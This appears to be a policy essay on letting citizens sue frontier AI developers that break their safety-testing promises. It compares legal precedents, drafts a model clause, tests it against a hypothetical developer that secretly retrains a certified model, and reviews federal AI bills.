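Goldberg and Hansen draw on this history to argue that only governments should enforce AI regulation, leaving private suits to people who have suffered harm. They say lawyers look for small technical violations, seek a fixed sum for each of thousands of people, and threaten damages so large that even an innocent company settles. The lawyers collect most of the benefit. A regulator, by contrast, investigates before it acts and can let an honest company correct its mistake.

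The Illinois record supports the complaint about multiplied damages. No sensible estimate of the harm from White Castle's scans comes near $17 billion. Goldberg and Hansen find the same pattern in the federal statute on unwanted calls and texts, which allows up to $1,500 per message. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under that statute in 2024, 67 percent more than in 2023.

*False Marking Gold Rush* (2024) examines how Congress ran into this problem with patents. Anyone could sue a company that falsely marked a product as patented, for a fine of up to $500, and keep half. In late 2009, an appeals court held that the fine applied to each item. One plaintiff sued Solo Cup over more than 21 billion disposable cups and lids, which put the theoretical maximum fine above $10 trillion. Solo Cup won, but hundreds of other suits followed the 2009 ruling, until Congress abolished the bounty in 2011.

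In all these cases, the defendant owes a fixed sum for every fingerprint scan, text or cup, whatever harm it caused. In Clean Water Act suits, by contrast, the plaintiff gets no damages, and a judge sets the penalty after considering, among other things, how serious the violations were and how much the company gained. Goldberg and Hansen also claim that lawyers in private AI suits would keep the statutory penalties, but that would depend on how the legislature wrote the law. Water polluters pay their penalties to the Treasury, and in fraud cases the government keeps at least 70 percent of the money recovered.

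Their evidence that lawyers take most of the money is also weaker than it looks. They cite a Chamber of Progress study of Illinois class actions, in which plaintiffs received $506 on average and lawyers $11.5 million. Chamber of Progress is a technology lobbying group. The first figure is per person and the second is per case. If 50,000 people each received $506, they would get $25.3 million in total, more than twice the lawyers' fee. The lawyers' share may still be too high, but this comparison can't show that.

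Goldberg and Hansen's best example of good public enforcement is California's consumer-privacy law. Attorney General Rob Bonta reported in 2021 that three quarters of the companies his office had warned came into compliance. Private enforcement can include warnings too. Under the Clean Water Act, citizens must give a polluter 60 days' notice before suing, so the polluter has much the same chance to comply. A legislature that liked this approach could require notice from private plaintiffs as well.

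The fraud record suggests that government lawyers are not enough on their own. The Justice Department could already sue under the False Claims Act, yet relators brought it thousands of cases it had not started and won billions in cases it declined. In Texas, only the attorney general could enforce the state's biometric law, and the first suit took 13 years. These examples do not prove that officials would neglect AI, and several attorneys general sued OpenAI within months of a highly visible attack. But a skipped test is more like secret fraud or unnoticed data collection, where private enforcers found or pursued violations that officials had not.

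Goldberg and Hansen also argue that a class action on behalf of mostly uninjured people can hurt the few who were injured, because the settlement may extinguish their claims in exchange for a small payment. This is a real danger when a suit seeks damages for everyone. A citizen suit that seeks only a court order and a penalty payable to the state does not settle anyone's claim for compensation, so a person later injured by an AI model could still sue.

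## What conditions would make private enforcement work for frontier AI?

A law that lets citizens sue over broken safety promises could still change nothing, for example if the promises are too vague to judge or the courts are too slow to matter. Nine conditions seem most important.

### What the law would have to supply

The promise must be precise enough for a judge to tell whether the developer kept it. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, criticises Meta's framework for separating its risk levels by whether a model gives "significant uplift" to an attack or would "uniquely enable" it. Honest experts could disagree about either phrase. Ayobami would define each level by observable abilities, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and attach a fixed action to each level. This helps, but experts could still argue about what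 counts as full automation. A promise to complete a named test before release leaves much less room for argument.

Outsiders also need evidence before they sue. The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have sent licensed auditors into large developers every six months with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress may uncover some evidence itself. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes. From January, those leaders will be able to issue subpoenas, and a plaintiff could use anything their committees publish.

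Someone must be able to sue before anyone is hurt. Negligence law does not allow this because it requires a legally recognised injury, as Keith (2026) explains in *Panel*, reporting on a congressional briefing. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) has the same gap, because it would make frontier developers strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) only after an AI model had caused catastrophic harm. A statute therefore has to make skipping a required test itself a ground for suing. It should also send these cases to state court, because a federal court would still require a concrete injury.

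The remedy must cost the developer more than it gained from the violation, even after discounting for the chance that the developer escapes liability. The discussion draft's maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day. A developer that released a model 30 days early would owe at most $30 million for that violation, compared with the $100 million gain in the earlier example. The court must also rule before the developer has collected most of that gain.

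Judges will need technical help from people who do not work for either side. They can already appoint their own experts, and a settlement can create a permanent body. The 2002 decree that settled the federal government's antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three software experts, who could inspect the company's source code to check its compliance.

A filter has to stop weak suits without stopping strong ones. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, makes a private enforcer certify that she has consulted someone with relevant expertise and send the supporting facts to the attorney general. Private enforcers still send thousands of notices a year, so a certificate alone may not filter out many suits.

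Plaintiffs need money while a case is running, but fee awards usually arrive only at the end, so grants would help groups that cannot wait. Under the US Supreme Court's *Buckhannon* decision (2001), a defendant in most federal cases can also avoid paying the plaintiff's lawyers by giving in before judgment. A developer sued over a missing test could therefore run it late and avoid the fees. California's courts rejected this rule in 2004 and can award fees to a plaintiff whose suit caused the defendant to change its conduct.

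Finally, the right to sue must survive changes of government. California's legislature generally cannot repeal a law passed by ballot initiative without voters' approval, so an initiative would protect the right better than an ordinary statute, although Congress could still override it.

### Courts and release dates

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November, GPT-5.2 on 11 December and GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The gaps were about 14, 4 and 8 weeks. Releases come even faster across the industry. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each released a leading model between 12 and 24 November 2025.

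| Procedure | Time |
|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order in federal court | Often a few days; an order issued without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can usually extend it once |
| Hearing on a preliminary injunction after a California restraining order | Within 15 days, or 22 for good cause |
| Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI | Still pending after 45 days |
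| Musk's request for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI | 95 days |
| Musk's federal suit, from filing to verdict | About 21 months |

If a plaintiff had challenged GPT-5.1 on the day of its release and waited 95 days for a ruling, OpenAI would have released two newer models in the meantime. Musk did not win his injunction. The judge offered to speed up the trial, but it began more than a year later.

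A temporary restraining order is fast enough, but the plaintiff must normally persuade a judge that serious harm is imminent, often with very little evidence. A legislature could remove this obstacle by making deployment of a model before the promised test is complete sufficient grounds for an order. Florida's attorney general makes a similar argument about his state's consumer statute. Without such a rule, judges would have to work out the standard over many cases. The Institute for Law & AI warned US senators that courts may respond slowly because they can consider only the facts before them.

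Expert arbitration can also be quick. The International Chamber of Commerce expects an emergency arbitrator to rule within 15 days of receiving the file, and the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce expects a ruling within five. In Britain, either party to a construction contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. The loser must comply immediately but can reopen the dispute in court. This approach would suit a disagreement over whether a laboratory finished a test. However, arbitration requires either the developer's consent or a statute that imposes it. It is also usually private, so the law would have to make the ruling public.

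An automatic hold pauses an action without waiting for a decision. For example, if a losing bidder for a federal contract promptly protests to the Government Accountability Office, the agency normally cannot go ahead until the office rules, which it must do within 100 days. The agency can override the hold for urgent reasons.

If a lawsuit automatically puts a competitor's product on hold, companies can sue just to cause delay, as drug patents show. If the maker of a brand-name drug sues a generic competitor in time, regulators generally cannot approve the competitor's drug for up to 30 months. Some companies listed additional patents to obtain several holds in a row, until Congress restricted the practice in 2003. A frontier developer might likewise secretly pay a nonprofit to delay a rival with a lawsuit. An automatic hold therefore needs a short time limit and a rule against hidden sponsors.

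### A citizen-suit clause for one promise

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework not to deploy a frontier model until a named outside laboratory has completed a particular biological test. A state could make that promise enforceable with a clause like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Duty | No deployment until the laboratory completes the test and files a certificate in a public register. Deployment means giving customers access, publishing the weights, or using the model internally for anything except testing. |
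| Changes | The developer can weaken or drop the promise only for models it has not started training. |
| Plaintiffs | Any nonprofit at least two years old, or anyone who works for the developer. They need not prove an injury. Only one suit can proceed over each breach. |
| Notice | The plaintiff gives the developer and the attorney general 72 hours' notice, with a sworn statement from a witness or a qualified expert. |
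| Attorney general | May take over the case at any time. If the office then does nothing for 14 days, the plaintiff gets the case back. Only a judge can approve a dismissal or settlement. |
| Evidence | A court-appointed examiner inspects the records within five days of the filing. The plaintiff's lawyers see the findings in confidence, but not the weights or dangerous biological details. |
| Hold | Deployment stops 48 hours after the plaintiff files, unless the developer produces a valid certificate or a judge refuses the hold. It ends after 21 days unless a judge extends it. |
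| Final remedy | An order against deployment until the test is complete, and a penalty of up to twice the gain the developer expected from releasing early or $5 million a day, whichever is greater. The money goes to a public fund for testing and enforcement grants. |
| Fees | The developer pays the plaintiff's reasonable costs if it loses or if it complies only after receiving notice. |
| Bad faith | A plaintiff who knowingly makes a false claim or hides a rival's funding pays the developer's costs and a fine, and cannot sue under the clause for five years. An honest mistake brings no penalty. |

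The Clean Water Act's 60-day notice period would be far too long here, because a month's head start would be over before the plaintiff could file. The attorney general can take over a case, much as the Justice Department can in fraud cases, but here the judge has more control over dismissals, so an official friendly to the defendant could not quietly end a strong case.

The clause concerns only whether the laboratory completed the test. This keeps the lawsuit simple, but a developer could legally release a model that failed. A legislature could require the laboratory to send every result to the attorney general, who would need a separate power to stop a dangerous release.

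### Running a breach through the clause

Imagine that a developer called Northgate sends a model to the laboratory, which tests it and files a certificate containing a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights do. Northgate then trains the model for three more weeks, which makes it much better at biology. It releases the new version under the old name, so everything appears to be in order to anyone who checks the register. A second test would have delayed the release by 30 days and cost Northgate $100 million.

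1. On day 4 after the release, an engineer tells a biosecurity nonprofit about the extra training.
2. On day 6, the nonprofit gives notice and attaches her sworn statement.
3. On day 9, the attorney general has not acted, so the nonprofit files its suit.
4. On day 11, the hold begins, and Northgate's customers go back to its previous model.
5. On day 14, the examiner reports that the fingerprints do not match.
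6. On day 16, the judge extends the hold until the laboratory has tested the new version.

If the gain comes in evenly, Northgate keeps about $37 million from the 11 days before the hold, then faces a penalty of up to $200 million. Let *p* be the chance that someone catches Northgate and the case goes this way. Northgate's expected profit from the breach, in millions of dollars, is

(1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × (37 − 200).

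This falls below zero once *p* exceeds about 0.38. If the court took three months instead, Northgate would collect the whole $100 million before paying the penalty, and *p* would have to exceed 0.5.

The clause bases the penalty on the gain Northgate expected from the full 30 days, which its own sales forecasts may show. If the penalty were instead twice what Northgate had earned before the hold, it would be only $73 million, and *p* would have to exceed 0.73. A fast court would then make the breach harder to deter than a slow one, because Northgate would have earned less before the hold and the penalty would be smaller.

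If the engineer says nothing, people outside the company probably won't discover the switch, although the examiner could check the fingerprints of a few released models at random. If Northgate has already published the weights, the hold will not remove copies that others already have.

The fingerprint rule also delays honest developers, who often update their models, sometimes to fix a security flaw. They should not have to wait a month for permission to make a model safer. The clause would need an exception for small updates, and lawyers would then argue about what counts as small.

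Northgate could also challenge the hold itself. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), the US Supreme Court rejected a procedure that let a plaintiff place a claim on a man's home without first giving him a hearing, even though there was no emergency. The 48-hour delay gives Northgate a chance to object, but a judge might consider it too short. Northgate might also argue that publishing a model is speech that the government may not block in advance.

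### Secret internal use

The clause works much less well if Northgate never releases the model. Suppose it uses an untested model on its own servers to design a successor. This violates the clause, but perhaps 20 employees know and no customers are using the model, so no outsider has a reason to send a notice. Northgate could also describe the work as testing, which the clause allows.

The gain is also hard to measure because it consists of faster research. The minimum penalty of $5 million a day may not deter a developer that expects the successor to be worth billions.

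A state could require developers to register every model above a computing threshold within two weeks of finishing its training. The register would then show which models lacked a test certificate, and auditors could compare it with each developer's computing records. This would catch careless developers more reliably than dishonest ones, who could leave a model off the register and disguise its training in their records. Protected employees would probably remain the best source of evidence.

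The FRONTIER Act would provide a stronger remedy. It would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the secretary would first have to know about the model, and proving an imminent catastrophic risk is much harder than proving that a test is incomplete. It would help to let employees and nonprofits petition the secretary and to require an answer within days.

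### The bills before Congress

The main federal proposals let private people sue for harm or give officials power to prevent it, but none appears to let the public sue over a skipped test before anyone is hurt.

| Proposal | Who could act | Over what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals and state attorneys general, among others | Harm from defective or inadequately described AI products | Senate bill from 2025 |
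| CLAIM Act | People harmed by AI agents | Conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it | House discussion draft of 7 October |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Federal and state attorneys general could seek to block hacking; developers could also face civil liability | Hacking by AI agents | Announced in the autumn |
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly federal officials | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk | House bill from 23 July, under revision |

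The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products, according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists one claim under the bill that could enforce a safety promise directly: breach of express warranty, which means breaking a specific promise about a product. If a developer falsely told a hospital that an outside laboratory had tested its model, and the model then harmed the hospital, the hospital might have such a claim. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill's main sections as concerning "harm to business or consumer", so a skipped test that hurt nobody would probably not support a claim.

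Lori Trahan proposed the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in response to AI agents that cause harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Hugging Face, for example, might be able to sue OpenAI without having a contract with it. The National Law Review reported that the draft would leave state law in place. The Act would encourage developers to contain their agents, but a nonprofit that learned of a containment failure before an attack would have to sue under another law.

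Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would allow some preventive action, because officials could sue over attempts and conspiracies as well as completed hacks. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says developers would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A framework that discussed the danger could help prove that a developer knew about it. Hawley also opposes an antitrust exemption for AI companies, so he might block a law that would let developers agree to pause.

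The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, comes closest to enforcing safety frameworks. That draft would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks or face civil penalties and injunctions, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Injunctions would fill a gap in the state statutes, but officials could still choose not to enforce a plan.

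Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. But according to The Fulcrum's summary, the administration's legislative framework urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits and to protect developers when others misuse their tools. Under that approach, people could sue after some kinds of harm, but nobody would have a new way to enforce a commitment before harm occurs.

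### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then dies, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

Even a united Democratic party would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and, if every member voted, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. President Trump continues to encourage the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A bipartisan measure such as the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring said had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, therefore has a better chance than a citizen-suit bill that only Democrats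 support.

The elections also reduced the risk that Congress will override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trump ordered federal agencies that December to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order used federal funding as leverage, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

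The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A citizen-suit clause in one of those laws would probably have disappeared too. But Hujber noted that the draft spared common-law remedies, generally applicable laws and rules on how people use or deploy AI. A hospital could still have sued over a testing promise in its contract.

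Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not yet accepted, would displace only less strict state laws, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. A state citizen-suit clause should survive such a rule, although developers could argue that "strict" refers to safety duties, not to who enforces them. Congress could settle the question with one sentence preserving private remedies under state law.

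Marsha Blackburn's draft Senate bill, the Trump America AI Act, would also displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The bill would let people sue developers over harm from AI and prevent developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains. The limit on such contracts would help customers, whose contracts often cap what they can recover.

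### Can judges assess frontier risk?

Judges are not trained to decide whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the task is getting harder. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes more difficult as models become more powerful, partly because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

In the Northgate case, the judge does not have to make that assessment. She compares two fingerprints, decides whether an update falls within an exception and calculates a penalty. Judges handle comparable questions in patent and accounting disputes, with help from experts.

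Someone still has to choose a test that detects the danger. Ayobami describes how bank regulation dealt with a similar problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the economic scenarios they used to test their own finances. Afterwards, the Federal Reserve set the scenarios, though banks could use their own models to estimate the effects. A public body could likewise choose the biological tests and replace them when they became too easy, leaving judges only to enforce the requirement to run them.

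The objection is much stronger against a promise to stop training if safeguards are "inadequate". A judge who misjudged the safeguards could halt a safe project or allow a dangerous one, so judges should probably not decide that question directly in private suits. A plaintiff could instead ask the judge to order an expert review the developer had promised, and officials with emergency powers could act on the result.

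### Developers that escape

If a clause enforces voluntary promises, a reckless developer can avoid it by promising nothing. The legislature can fix this by requiring the same test from every developer above a certain size that offers a model in the state.

Even then, some developers would fall below the threshold. Ayobami points out that better algorithms can make a model dangerous with less computing power than regulators expected. He suggests letting regulators extend the rules, case by case, to models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. This would cover more of the dangerous models, but a plaintiff could sue only after the regulator had added the model, so private enforcement would again depend on an official.

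American courts have little power over foreign developers, except those that sell to Americans. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States, which would make it easier to serve them with a lawsuit. But an order to stop selling an untested model would not keep Americans from downloading its weights from a foreign website.

A short delay reduces careful developers' lead much less than a long one does, so a legislature could begin with short tests that every developer selling in its market must complete.
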